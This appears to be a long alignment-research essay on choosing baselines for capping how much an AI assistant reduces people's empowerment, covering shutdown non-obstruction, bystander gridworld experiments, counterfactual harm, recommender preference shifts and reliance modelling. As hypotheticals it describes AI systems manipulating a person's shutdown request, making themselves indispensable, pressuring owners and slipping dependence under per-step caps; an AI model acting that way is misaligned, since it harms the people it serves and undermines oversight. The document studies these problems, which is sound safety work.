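Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, made non-obstruction precise for an AI that a person can shut down. The AI makes a first decision, the person chooses whether to ask it to shut down, and the AI then decides whether to comply. Carey and Everitt consider changes in what the person wants, with matching changes in what the person asks for. The AI is non-obstructive if, under each change, the person does at least as well as they would if the AI shut down.

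They prove that this is equivalent to two conditions, as long as the changes don't make the person less vigilant:

- The AI always shuts down when the person asks.
- The AI keeps the person vigilant, meaning that they ask for shutdown whenever they can expect to be worse off if the AI continues.

One of their examples is a chatbot that manipulates the person's request and then does the opposite of what they ask. It has worked out what the person wants, so it still shuts down exactly when it should. By the person's actual values, nothing has gone wrong. But if the person had wanted only for the chatbot to obey, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if it shut down. Considering other goals the person could have had therefore shows a loss of control that can't be seen from the outcome alone.

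The reference point differs from Turner's, though. The AI shuts down after its first decision has taken effect, so both outcomes being compared include any harm from that decision. Suppose the assistant replaces the locks on all but one of the sixteen rooms with locks that only it can open. If it then shuts down, the person can use one room. If it keeps running and opens one more, the person is better off than after a shutdown, although without the assistant they would have had all sixteen.

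Carey and Everitt recognise that non-obstruction lets an AI make itself indispensable. To prevent this, they add a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero. The designer can choose what zero represents. If it represents how well off the person would have been without the AI, caution applies a no-deployment baseline to the world after shutdown. In the example, the assistant couldn't replace the locks unless the person could still open the doors once the assistant was off.

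Vigilance and caution both depend on the person's true utility function, as Carey and Everitt acknowledge. A designer who knew that function could tell the AI to maximise it, whereas a limit on empowerment doesn't require knowing it.

### Bystanders and a random assistant

A designer can also keep the assistant in the comparison and change how it behaves. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first described its bystander experiments in November 2025. The later version, with Zhang as a fourth author, introduced the formula for a bystander's loss relative to a reference policy.

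In the experiments, an assistant shares a small grid with two simulated people, a user and a bystander. Each person earns a reward for reaching a goal, and one person's reward doesn't reduce the other's. The assistant doesn't know either goal. It learns to maximise one of four stand-ins for the user's control:

- an estimate of the user's empowerment
- the variance of the positions where the user might end up, which is the measure from *AvE*
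- the number of different positions the user can reach
- the entropy of those positions, which also depends on how likely each one is

The first version used four hand-designed grids. In one, the assistant could only push boxes, and in another it could also pull them. In the other two it had no body and could move any box, and in one of these it could also freeze the bystander for four steps. The bystander lost empowerment in every grid under every objective. In the grid with pushing and pulling, the assistant pushed a box into a corridor and blocked the bystander's way out, although stepping aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant that could freeze the bystander did so more often as training went on.

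Yang and colleagues also moved the goals and a key around in one of these grids to make 110 layouts, and the bystander lost empowerment in 106 of them. They noted that such losses require a bottleneck, like a narrow corridor, and don't occur in every layout. The later version uses 400 random five-by-five layouts to test how common they are. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 per cent of cases, depending on what it could do and which objective it maximised. These layouts still make such losses somewhat more likely, because the generating program starts the user in a spot where boxes can trap them, so the rates apply to places where the user needs help, not to places in general.

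Yang and colleagues then tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this one raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. (An appendix to the first version reverses these shares, with a rise in 51 layouts and none in 55.) The bystander's reward rose but the user's fell, which Yang and colleagues suggest may be acceptable, depending on whose interests the assistant should serve. They also doubt that the method would scale to many bystanders, since the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

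Under the joint objective, a gain to the bystander counts as much as an equal gain to the user, so the assistant may give up help for the user to make the bystander better off than before. A limit on the bystander's losses would require less, because it would give the assistant no reason to do that.

### The bystander who starts out trapped

The reference policy in the later version chooses uniformly at random among the assistant's actions. Yang and colleagues call this "no assistance", but a random assistant still pushes boxes and sometimes gets in people's way.

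Suppose a box traps the bystander from the start, and the trained assistant never touches it. Yang and colleagues treat this as disempowerment by omission, but whether it counts as a loss depends on the reference. Say a random assistant has a 1 in 20 chance of clearing the box at each step, the box then stays clear, and the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment when free and none when trapped. After 50 steps, the length of an episode in these experiments, the bystander is free with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.92. Compared with the random assistant, the trained assistant has therefore caused an expected loss of about 1.85 bits by leaving the box where it was. An idle assistant would have left it there too, so compared with that reference the loss is zero.

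Using a randomly acting assistant as the baseline can hide losses for a bystander who starts out free. Suppose the assistant has twenty actions, one of which freezes the bystander for four steps. A random assistant keeps the bystander frozen 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, of the time. If the bystander has 2 bits of empowerment when free and none when frozen, the baseline is about 1.63 bits. A trained assistant that keeps the bystander frozen a sixth of the time leaves them with an average of 1.67 bits. This counts as a small gain over the random baseline, even though the bystander has 0.33 bits less than they would with an idle assistant.

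Some of the findings don't depend on the reference. The joint objective left bystanders with more empowerment than the original objective did, and any shared reference cancels out of that difference. It also cancels when average loss is compared between two objectives, if the assistant's abilities and the layouts are the same. The blocked corridor and the deliberate freezing would still count as losses if the reference were an assistant that never pushed the box or froze anyone.

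The rates of loss depend on the reference, since a different one could change whether any given layout counts as a loss. Comparisons between assistants with different abilities also depend on it. If the reference is a random assistant, changing the assistant's abilities changes the reference too, because a random assistant that can move any box on the grid disturbs more than one that has to walk up to each box. An idle reference would stay the same if a bodiless assistant were given more abilities.

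An assistant with a body complicates this further, because people can't walk through it. If it starts in a corridor, an idle assistant blocks the way for the whole episode, while one that acts at random soon moves away. Without the assistant, the corridor would be clear from the start. Idle and absent assistants therefore give different baselines even if nobody plans around the assistant.

The published rates all use the random reference. The first version also used a different test, which counted a bystander as disempowered if their empowerment fell and the user's rose between the first five and the last five rounds of training. The reference in that test is a barely trained assistant, which still acts almost at random, so this is a weak check. Yang and colleagues don't report rates for an idle reference, though these would take little work to add because an idle policy needs no training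 and the code is public.

The later version also has a proof about when losses occur, which concerns actions that help the user but harm the bystander. It splits the bystander's loss into two parts. One comes from the assistant choosing these actions more often than the reference does, and the other from everything else. If the assistant chooses them more often by at least η in total, and each causes the bystander a loss of at least δ, the first part is at least η × δ. This result also depends on the reference, because a random assistant takes some of these actions by chance.

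The empowerment estimate also uses random actions. To estimate how much control a person has, the algorithm tries each of their possible next actions, then has everyone, including the person and the assistant, move at random. It measures how much information the first action gives about where the person ends up. Suppose someone can turn left or right twice and so reach any of four rooms. They have 2 bits of empowerment if both choices count, but the algorithm estimates 1 bit because it treats the second turn as random. It also ignores what the trained assistant would do, so the bystander's estimated empowerment is the same whether the assistant is about to freeze them or would never do so.

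### Expert and simpler substitutes

Krakovna and colleagues note that inaction can be defined as following a baseline policy, and they choose one that always does nothing. The same formulas work with any other policy. In the house example, the person actually has 1 bit at step 3, and in every case they rent out half of whatever rooms are left at step 2. The choice of substitute policy changes the loss at step 3 as follows.

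| What takes the assistant's place | Person's empowerment at step 3 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| An older assistant that also wedges the door | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| An assistant that tosses a coin to decide whether to wedge the door | 1.5 on average | 0.5 |
| An idle assistant | 2 | 1 |
| A simple pump controller that saves half the flooded rooms | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| An expert-designed policy that stops the flood | 3 | 2 |

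Whenever the substitute would do something useful, the assistant's failure to do it counts as a loss of empowerment. This happens by accident with a random substitute, as in the case of the trapped bystander, and by design with an expert-designed one.

An expert substitute could solve the red-light problem, in which the stepwise baseline gave the agent no reason to brake. Suppose a careful driver replaces the idle agent in both the comparison and the rollouts. The agent is not penalized for accelerating, because the careful driver in the rollout brakes in time. If the agent coasts at the light, where the careful driver would brake, it is penalized for the 4 bits of empowerment the pedestrian loses, so it now has a reason to brake.

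The wedged door works the same way if the expert would notice the wedge and pull it out at step 2. The assistant then incurs no penalty for wedging the door at step 1, and incurs a 1-bit penalty only if it leaves the wedge in at step 2.

Such a policy is hard to get, and Lindner and colleagues regard this as an open problem for tasks that need continuous control. The substitute only has to be safe, not good at the assistant's task, so a driver who pulls over and stops might be enough. But a designer can set the standard too high. If the baseline is an expert who would save all eight flooded rooms, an assistant that saves six counts as causing a loss, even though the owner is much better off than if it had been idle. With a tight cap on losses, the owner might have to do without its help.

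A simpler system is easier to obtain. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest one for an AI whose only output is a message. A coherent message would itself show that the AI had been on, so they also put something in the box that can produce one if the AI stays off. This could be a person, a less intelligent AI, a chatbot or a random selection of messages from the internet.

However, an AI penalized for any difference from a chatbot has a reason to imitate the chatbot perfectly. Armstrong and Levinstein avoid this by comparing only the cases where things turn out well. Suppose the AI recommends one of a thousand stocks, and its substitute picks one at random. The AI has to keep the world close to how it would be if the substitute had happened to pick the best stock, so it can give good advice but can't do much else.

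A limit that counts only losses doesn't need this device, because it already lets the assistant do better than its substitute. But it works poorly when the substitute is bad. If the owner's previous assistant also wedged doors, as in the first row of the table, the jammed door doesn't count as a loss when that assistant is the reference.

### What the person expected

The baseline could also be what the person expected the assistant to do. In an online exchange about what people mean by impact, one participant suggested this as the natural baseline and gave the example of traffic. If every other driver did nothing from this moment on, their cars would crash and the roads would jam, so compared with that baseline, other drivers have a huge impact on everyone all the time just by driving normally. Compared with what people expect, normal driving has almost no impact, and a driver who passes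 out at the wheel has a large one.

The other participant preferred a baseline in which the other drivers had never left their garages. But the roads would then be empty, so anyone whom traffic kept from driving at 120 miles an hour would count as affected by other people's cars. It is also unclear when a person's inaction should begin, since people, unlike agents in training, don't have episodes with a fixed start.

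The objection to using expectations was that they are subjective, that the designer has to ask people about them, and that a person may be unsure what they expected. Both participants doubted that the idea could be turned directly into a penalty, but thought it was a good guide to what people find impactful.

It offers a sensible way to decide which omissions count as losses of empowerment. If the owner bought the assistant to write letters, they didn't expect it to stop a flood, and the baseline at step 3 is 2 bits. If the seller promised that it would watch for floods, the baseline is 3 bits, whether or not the owner would otherwise have hired a caretaker. A bystander might expect only that someone else's assistant won't push boxes into their way. In that case, blocking the corridor counts as a loss, but leaving the bystander trapped doesn't.

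The method underestimates the loss for people who expect too little. Someone used to doors that jam might expect this one to jam too, and the measured loss would then be zero. Specifying before deployment what the assistant should do avoids part of the problem, because the baseline then depends on what the seller promised rather than on what the owner has learned to tolerate.

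## Setting aside what the person would have done anyway

All the baselines except the starting state leave out the renting of rooms at step 2, because their models predict that the owner would have rented them out anyway. That prediction must describe what a person would do without the assistant's influence, which nobody can observe once the assistant is running.

### Deciding alone, being told and being talked into it

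Suppose the person signs the lease at step 2. They may have decided alone. The assistant may instead have told them at step 1 that similar rooms nearby fetch a good rent, which they didn't know, or pressed them until they gave in. In the last two cases, they would have kept the rooms if the assistant had said nothing. The table shows how much of the measured loss comes from letting the rooms.

| Baseline | Person decides alone | Assistant mentions the rent | Assistant talks them into it |
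|---|---|---|---|
| Starting-state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Initial inaction | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, with rollouts | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stepwise inaction, without rollouts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No-deployment | 0 | 0 if the caretaker would have mentioned it, otherwise 1 | 1, unless the caretaker would have pressed them too |

Only the no-deployment baseline can distinguish the useful fact from the sales pitch, and only if the caretaker would have supplied one but not the other.

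Holding people's policies fixed, a common simplification in the model, hides both. Yang and colleagues do this for the user and the bystander when they compare assistants, and acknowledge that real people may adapt. The simplification does little harm in their gridworlds, where the assistant moves boxes and doesn't talk. But suppose a designer watches the owner for a month while the assistant is running, finds that the owner now accepts tenants, and uses that rule in both courses. The owner then rents out the rooms in the idle course too, so the measured loss is zero, even though a month of pressure produced the rule.

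A fixed policy can still capture persuasion if it includes how the person responds to what the assistant says. Carey and Everitt do this for a single choice, the request for shutdown. They acknowledge that their conditions allow other manipulation, such as of the person's mood or preferences, as long as the AI does enough good to make up for it. For example, an AI might cure cancer and also manipulate someone into giving it more computing power.

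### Choosing a default other than silence

These baselines share their logic with the counterfactual comparative account in the philosophy of harm. On this account, an event harms someone if they would have been better off had it not happened. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turned the account into a formula. They compare what happened with what would have happened under a default action, which need not be doing nothing:

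harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

U is how well off the person is, and the average runs over what could have happened under the default, given what did happen.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Both leave 80 per cent alive, but the first never kills anyone who would have lived without treatment, while the second does so in 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent, of cases. With no treatment as the default, the harm is therefore 0 for the first and 0.1 for the second.

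The formula carries over to empowerment. Suppose an old door jams by itself half the time, leaving the person with 2 bits of empowerment instead of 3. One assistant oils the door, which prevents 60 per cent of the jams and causes none. Another fits a new lock, which jams 20 per cent of the time, whether or not the old door would have jammed. Both leave the person with 2.8 bits on average, compared with 2.5 if the assistant does nothing, so comparing averages shows no loss. Comparing case by case gives an expected loss of 0 for the oil and 0.1 bits for the lock, because in 10 per cent of cases the lock jams when the old door would have opened. A limit on lost empowerment should also compare case by case, because otherwise gains for people whose doors the assistant opened offset losses for people whose doors it jammed.

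The figure of 0.1 depends on the assumption that the new lock fails independently of whether the old door would have jammed. The loss is 0 if the lock fails only where the old door would have jammed anyway, and 0.2 if it fails only where the old door would have stayed open. Nobody can tell from records of outcomes which is true, so a cautious designer would use 0.2.

Richens and colleagues let whoever asks whether an action caused harm choose the default action to compare it with. If Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs, she hasn't harmed him, because nobody expected her to give them away. But if Alice is a shop clerk and Bob has already paid for the clubs, the default is that she hands them over, so keeping them harms him.

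We can use this freedom to separate information from pressure. For an assistant that gives advice, the default could be a neutral adviser who sets out the relevant facts once and then stops. Suppose the owner has a 20 per cent chance of letting the rooms if the assistant says nothing, 50 per cent after hearing the facts, and 90 per cent after a sales pitch. Suppose also that neither the facts nor the pitch puts off anyone who would have let the rooms anyway. Compared with silence, the facts cause an expected loss of 0.3 bits and the pitch 0.7. Compared with the neutral adviser, the facts cause no loss and the pitch causes 0.4.

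Using a neutral adviser as the baseline also means that some omissions count as losses. If the facts would have stopped the owner from signing a ruinous lease, an assistant that withheld them has caused a loss. But it is hard to decide which facts are relevant. An assistant that tells only true stories about bad tenants is also giving information, so the designer has to specify what the adviser would cover rather than rely on what the assistant chose to mention.

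### Learning the undisturbed course from data

The percentages in the last example have to come from somewhere. Research on recommender systems, which choose what to show people online, has the most developed method for estimating them. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, wanted to know how a recommender would change its users' preferences before anyone deployed it. Their method works as follows:

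1. Collect records of what past recommenders showed people and what they chose.
2. Train a model to infer each person's current preferences from that history. The model never observes preferences directly, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the model to predict the choices.
3. Simulate how each person's preferences would develop under a new recommender.
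4. Simulate the same people under a baseline, and compare.

Ideally, their baseline would be how preferences develop in someone who has access to all content and can take it all in. No such person exists, so they use a recommender that shows items at random and call the result "natural preference shifts". Their second baseline is the person's initial preferences. They connect this choice to the choice of baseline in research on side effects. The random recommender resembles a random reference policy, and initial preferences resemble the starting-state baseline. As one would expect, a system optimised only for initial preferences would act to keep people's preferences from changing.

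Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when the researchers judged its choices by the preferences users ended up with, but −1.09 when they judged them by natural preferences. Adding both baselines to the training objective lowered the first score to 5.28 and raised the second to 4.57. So the recommender got less engagement but no longer steered users toward tastes that were easier to satisfy. The researchers had designed the simulation so that steering would increase engagement, and they don't claim the results would carry over to real users.

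Those scores use the simulation's true preferences. The learned model also ranked the penalized recommender higher, but it estimated the two scores under natural preferences as 2.05 and 3.88. That difference of 1.83 misses about two thirds of the true difference, 5.66. A correct ranking may be enough to train an assistant with a penalty, but a cap requires knowing the actual size of the loss.

The method suits empowerment better than preferences in one respect. Carroll and colleagues note that a designer could predict behaviour directly, without the assumed rule for choices, but would then not learn the preferences behind the behaviour. Limiting lost empowerment doesn't require knowing those preferences. The designer only has to predict whether the owner would let the rooms, and could do this using records of how often many owners let rooms after hearing different things from their assistants.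 The records have to be varied, because if every assistant in them pushed its owner to let, they wouldn't show what owners do without that pressure.

Where such records don't exist, a designer can use an existing model. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) describes drawing on models from psychology and from opinion dynamics, the study of how people's opinions change as they interact. One such model assumes that people move toward beliefs close to those they already hold.

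Later work casts doubt on how much a good estimate would settle. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, describe a system that can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob values this at −100 in his natural state, but at +100 each time once the system has turned him into a conspiracy theorist. Over more than two steps, a system that maximises his satisfaction at each moment will therefore always convert him.

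Most people would side with the original Bob. But the same mathematics can describe a change that people would welcome, and the paper concludes that the formal structure alone may not show which preferences should count. It compares eight ways of defining alignment for people whose preferences change, and all of them either permit undesirable influence or are so cautious that the AI should do nothing in many settings. So even with a perfect forecast of what the owner of the house would have done, the designer must still decide whether the assistant's influence was legitimate. Using the neutral adviser is one way to build that decision into the baseline.

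### When the assistant gets there first

A baseline can also miss a loss when it predicts the person's behaviour correctly. Suppose that at step 2 the owner, instead of letting rooms, is about to lock four of the remaining eight to save on heating, and the assistant locks them first, in the same step. The owner has 2 bits of empowerment either way, so every baseline that predicts their behaviour gives a loss of zero, even though they have lost the chance to change their mind.

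The owner may also have lost the key. If they had locked the rooms themselves, they could have unlocked them again, so a measure with a long enough horizon would count eight rooms in the comparison course and four in the actual one, a loss of 1 bit. A longer horizon doesn't help if the owner was about to do something permanent, such as bricking up the doorway. The only loss then comes from the chance that they might have stopped before laying the first brick. If the model assigns this a probability of 10 per cent, the expected loss is 0.1 bits. If it assigns a probability of zero, the expected loss is also zero, so the measure gives people less protection the more predictable they are.

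Philosophers call this the pre-emption problem. Ben Bradley raised it against the counterfactual comparative account in 2012 with a case in which Batman dies of a heart attack just before a flaming cannonball would have killed him. The account implies that the heart attack didn't harm him, though Bradley grants that Batman would have little reason to care which of the two killed him. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, replies that the heart attack is harmful in one respect but not overall, since Batman would have died anyway. Hanna's reply is weaker for the locked rooms, because a person who is about to lock a door may still decide not to.

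In Bradley's stronger case, adapted from Alastair Norcross, a man in a rage chokes a philosopher. Thanks to anger management, he only chokes the philosopher, whom he would otherwise have dismembered. The account implies that the choking was a benefit. Hanna repairs the account by comparing the choking with a course in which the attacker, who acted freely, does nothing of that kind. The inaction baselines already include this repair because they compare the assistant with an idle one. An assistant that would otherwise have locked all eight rooms therefore gets no credit for locking four. But these baselines don't fix what the owner would otherwise have done.

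Richens and colleagues have a fix for that too. In their example, Alice robs Bob, and if she hadn't, Eve would have robbed him a moment later. They remove Alice's robbery from the comparison but keep Eve's actual behaviour, which was not to rob Bob. He therefore keeps his golf clubs in the comparison, and Alice has harmed him. In the house, the owner didn't lock the rooms, because the assistant locked them first. If the comparison keeps the owner's actual behaviour, the owner has 3 bits in the idle course and the loss is 1 bit.

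This repair brings back the problem with persuasion. When the assistant talks an owner into renting out the rooms, renting them out is still the owner's actual choice. If the comparison keeps that choice fixed, the rooms are rented out in both courses of events, so the renting doesn't count towards the measured loss.

A designer could instead measure the person's options just after the assistant acts, without predicting their choice. If the assistant does nothing, the owner still has twelve outcomes, or about 3.6 bits, as with the freedom to let rooms. If the assistant locks four rooms for good, only four outcomes remain, or 2 bits. *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit* (Thieme) similarly bases the comparison on the alternatives relevant to the question a situation raises. Here the relevant alternative is presumably to leave the decision to the owner.

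| How the comparison treats the person's choice | Assistant talks them into letting four rooms | Assistant locks four rooms they were about to lock |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts it separately for each course | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Keeps it as it actually was | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it open and counts every option | 0 | 1.6 |

None of these treatments covers both persuasion and preemption. An assistant that persuades someone changes which option they take but leaves the options in place, so the comparison has to predict what they would have chosen. When the assistant acts before the person does, it takes the options away, and the loss should be measured without assuming which one the person would have picked. The best available approach seems to be computing the first and third rows and counting the larger loss.

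The third row could penalize favours, since an assistant that locks the rooms at the owner's request also leaves the owner only four outcomes. The designer can avoid this by assessing the assistant's rule instead of the single act. Locking the rooms only when asked leaves all twelve outcomes open to the owner, while locking them regardless leaves four.

Requests can also conflict over time. In one example from the 2024 paper on changing preferences, Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks it to disregard that instruction. A limit that protects the chance to change one's mind favours the later request, even if Alice wanted to be held to her decision when she made it.

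Other proposals rely on causation. *What it means for an event to harm* defends the view that an event harms people if it causes them to be worse off than they were before (a historical baseline). On this baseline, the owner's empowerment fell from 3 bits just before the assistant locked the rooms to 2 bits just after, whatever the owner was about to do. This resembles a comparison with the current state, except that the assistant must also have caused the loss. That condition excludes the effects of the person's own decisions without requiring a forecast of them, but it doesn't settle whether an owner who gave in to a sales pitch made their own decision.

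*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) also uses causation, together with a default level of well-being. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome below that level. When testing for causation, one may hold any set of other events as they actually were. Richens and colleagues object that this finds too much harm. In their example, an officer doesn't rescue a drowning soldier, whom a sniper then shoots. If the officer had tried, a different sniper would have shot the soldier. Holding the second sniper's inaction fixed makes the officer a cause of the death, although no rescue could have succeeded. An empowerment limit based on this definition would probably blame assistants for losses they could not have prevented.

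### Two assistants and one door

The assistant's act can also make no difference because another assistant is doing the same thing. Suppose two assistants work in the house, and at step 3 each jams the same door. Either jam alone would take the person from 2 bits to 1. If the first assistant had been idle, the second would still have jammed the door and left the person with 1 bit, so the first assistant's measured loss is 1 − 1 = 0. The second's is also 0. If both had been idle, the person would have 2 bits, so the joint loss is 2 − 1 = 1 bit.

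The opposite can happen when two doors lead to the same rooms and each assistant jams one door. The person loses access to the rooms only because both doors are jammed.

| Which assistant is idle in the comparison | Loss if both jam the same door | Loss if each jams one of two doors |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Second only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Adding up the individual losses gives 0 bits with one door and 2 bits with two, although the person has lost 1 bit in each case. To divide that bit between the assistants, someone can make them act one at a time, record how much each adds to the loss, and average over both orders. This gives each assistant half a bit in either case.

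The repair from Richens and colleagues doesn't help with the single door, because it keeps the second assistant's actual behaviour, which included jamming the door.

Neil Feit's paper "Plural Harm" (2015) presents the philosophical counterpart of the joint baseline. When two people shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed, neither shot makes the victim worse off than they would have been without it. Feit argues that the shots harm the victim together. Under his basic principle, the harm comes from the smallest group of events without which the victim would have been better off, which excludes irrelevant events. A third assistant watering the plants would not belong to the group that jammed the door.

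Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023), in *Plural harm*, argue that such accounts fail. In one of their cases, which has the same structure as the two doors, two people each inject a victim with a substance that is harmless on its own, but the mixture is deadly. If only the smallest groups that pass the test count, each injection harms the victim but the two together don't, because each injection passes the test alone. Feit's fuller version also counts groups made up of harmful groups, so it can count the same group as both harmful and beneficial. For example, someone takes two painkillers when one would have cured their headache, and gets heartburn. Each pill made them worse off, so the two together count as harmful, but they also count as beneficial because the person would have been worse off with neither.

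These are serious objections to a theory of what harm is. They matter less for a limit measured in bits, because the designer doesn't have to say which group did the harm. Suppose a flood threatens eight of a house's sixteen rooms, and either of two assistants could save them all with a pump. Both switch on their pumps, a fuse blows, and the electric doors to four rooms stay shut. The person can now use twelve rooms, or about 3.6 bits. If either assistant had stayed idle, the other would have saved all sixteen rooms, or 4 bits, so each assistant has an individual loss of about 0.4 bits. If both had stayed idle, the person would have had eight rooms, or 3 bits, so there is no joint loss. These results are consistent because the individual loss is measured against one assistant staying idle and the joint loss against both staying idle.

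The pump example also shows why the joint baseline can't replace the individual ones. Suppose one assistant's pump saves all sixteen rooms and the other assistant then jams the doors to eight of them. The person has eight rooms, or 3 bits, the same as if both assistants had been idle, so the joint loss is zero. If only the second assistant had been idle, the person would have had all sixteen rooms, or 4 bits, so the loss against that baseline is 1 bit. Richens and colleagues similarly argue that stealing from Bob is still harmful if someone else takes pity and repays him. A limit therefore needs to apply to each assistant separately and to the group.

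The timing of the two jams also matters. Carlson and colleagues describe a second shooter who hits an already dead victim with a shot that would otherwise have been fatal. Under the accounts of plural harm they discuss, both shots belong to the harmful group, although the second had no effect on the victim. The stepwise baseline handles the equivalent case in the house well, with one adjustment. If the second assistant jams a door that is already stuck, its penalty is zero because doing nothing would also have left the door stuck. The first assistant should receive the full penalty, but a rollout that predicts the second jam would penalize it only for the steps between the two jams. To prevent this, the rollout has to keep every assistant idle, not just the one the designer is assessing.

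Traffic researchers have built a similar measure. *Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) counts how many of one agent's possible moves another agent takes away. The measure compares against a prescribed move for each agent, which can reflect the rules of the road, so the baseline is what others ought to do rather than inaction. *Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (2026) extends the measure to groups. In its example of a robot crossing the path of pedestrians, one agent has no effect on another's options on its own, but together with a third agent it removes two of them.

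The number of groups to check grows quickly. Two assistants form three possible groups, counting each one alone, and ten form 1,023. A designer could check each assistant alone and all of them together, and look at smaller groups only if the joint loss is over the cap. That still requires someone who knows about all the assistants in the house. A company whose assistants share a building can at least compare against what would happen if all its own copies were idle. This comparison is useful because copies of the same system are especially likely to jam the same door.

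## When the assistant shifts the baseline itself

An assistant can also make a loss of empowerment disappear from the measurement by lowering the baseline, even if it doesn't intend to. People who use an assistant for years come to rely on it and forget how to manage alone. If the baseline is what they could do without the assistant, it falls as they forget, and the assistant passes the comparison more easily.

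### How small losses add up

In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman models an assistant that can only talk. In each round, the person follows its advice with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. The value of ε changes with use:

ε in the next round = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε)

Here η is how much the assistant's message builds reliance, and δ is how fast reliance fades. The factor 1 − ε is the room left for reliance to grow. Oberman's example is a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't work out the route alone, even though the driver's goals never changed.

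Oberman calls the equation a caricature. It uses the same number for a person's trust on every subject, and reliance grows at the same rate whether the advice is good or bad. It also leaves out people who use advice to make a different plan, such as a driver who guesses from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead and takes a third route.

Suppose ε starts at 0, each message has η = 0.01, and reliance doesn't fade. The first round adds 0.01 to ε, the second adds 0.0099 and the fiftieth about 0.006. Every round satisfies a rule that lets ε rise by at most 0.01 per round. But after 50 rounds ε is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 0.39, and the person follows the advice nearly two times in five. If reliance also fades at δ = 0.01, ε still reaches about 0.32 after 50 rounds and eventually levels off at 0.5.

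The same thing happens in bits. (This conversion is not in Oberman's paper.) Suppose the person picks one of the sixteen rooms in each round, and the advice at its worst always sends them to a different one. They then reach the room they picked with probability 1 − ε. Heitzig and Potham's 2026 formula, with ζ = 2, gives

power = log₂(16 × (1 − ε)²) = 4 + 2 log₂(1 − ε)

Each round multiplies 1 − ε by 0.99, so every round removes 0.029 bits. The person has lost 1.45 bits after 50 rounds and all 4 bits after 138. A cap of 0.03 bits per round would never have stopped the assistant.

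The stepwise inaction baseline has this problem when the designer caps the loss from each action, because every comparison starts from the ε that earlier rounds produced. A penalty per bit works better, since fifty losses of 0.029 bits add up to the full 1.45. The initial inaction baseline also works better, because ε would have stayed at 0 if the assistant had been silent from the start, so the comparison includes all 1.45 bits.

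Either way, the designer has to measure reliance itself. In Oberman's model, a message can build reliance even when it recommends what the person was already going to do. If the designer compares only which room the person ends up in, such a message appears to have no effect.

### What goes into the loss

Oberman's index of loss subtracts the expected value of the person's present course from what they could have attained alone at the outset, using their original goals for both. It assumes that on the present course the person does as well as they can, given the advice the assistant actually gives and how often they follow it. Oberman then splits the loss into three parts:

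loss = steered world + lost guarantee − credit for real help

- The steered-world term is what the person could have attained alone from the original state, minus what they could attain alone from the present one.
- The lost guarantee is what they could attain alone from the present state, minus what they can still secure whatever the assistant says.
- The credit is what they get with the assistant's actual advice, minus what they can secure.

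To find what a person can secure, one assumes that the assistant sends the worst possible messages and that the person, when not following its advice, chooses without regard to it. Oberman connects this to the republican idea of freedom, on which someone is unfree if another party could interfere with them at will, even if it never does. If the assistant could recommend anything the person might do, what the person can secure never rises as ε grows.

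Suppose an owner cares only about rent and could have earned 10 a month on their own. The assistant talked them into a poor lease, so the most they could now earn on their own is 8. They follow its advice so often that malicious advice could bring them down to 5. The advice they get is fairly good, and they earn 7. The steered-world term is 10 − 8 = 2, the lost guarantee is 8 − 5 = 3, and the credit is 7 − 5 = 2. The loss is 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which equals the 10 they could have earned on their own minus the 7 they earn.

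The credit suits a measure of how well the person is doing, but it is a problem for a limit on lost empowerment. Oberman describes an assistant that always tells people to do what they had already chosen. In the 50-round example, the person would go on exactly as before and the measured loss would be zero, even though they could now secure only about 61 per cent of what they could at the start. If the assistant later changed its advice, they would follow it two times in five. A limit should therefore be based on the guarantee without the credit. Otherwise good advice can offset dependence, much as stopping the flood could offset a jammed door under the initial inaction baseline.

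Oberman rejects empowerment as the unit for this index because a loss in bits doesn't show whether people can still get what they want. That is true, and the limit has this weakness because it is designed to work without knowing what they want. The split still works quite well in bits. Suppose the assistant has steered the owner into giving up eight of the sixteen rooms, and ε is 0.39. The owner could have had 4 bits alone at the start and could have 3 alone now, but can secure only about 1.55. The steered-world term is then 1 bit (4 − 3), and the lost guarantee is about 1.45 bits (3 − 1.55).

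### Counting from deployment or from today

The steered-world term looks larger or smaller depending on the day from which one counts. The following example adapts one in Oberman's supplement. An owner has a garden wing worth 1 to them in every round, and they can never get it back once they give it up. In every round, the assistant advises them to give it up, and ε stays at 0.1. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, keeping the wing for good is worth 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 10.

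At deployment, the probability that the owner will still have the wing after t rounds is 0.9ᵗ, and discounting multiplies this by another 0.9ᵗ. The sum over all rounds is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, so the loss is about 4.7.

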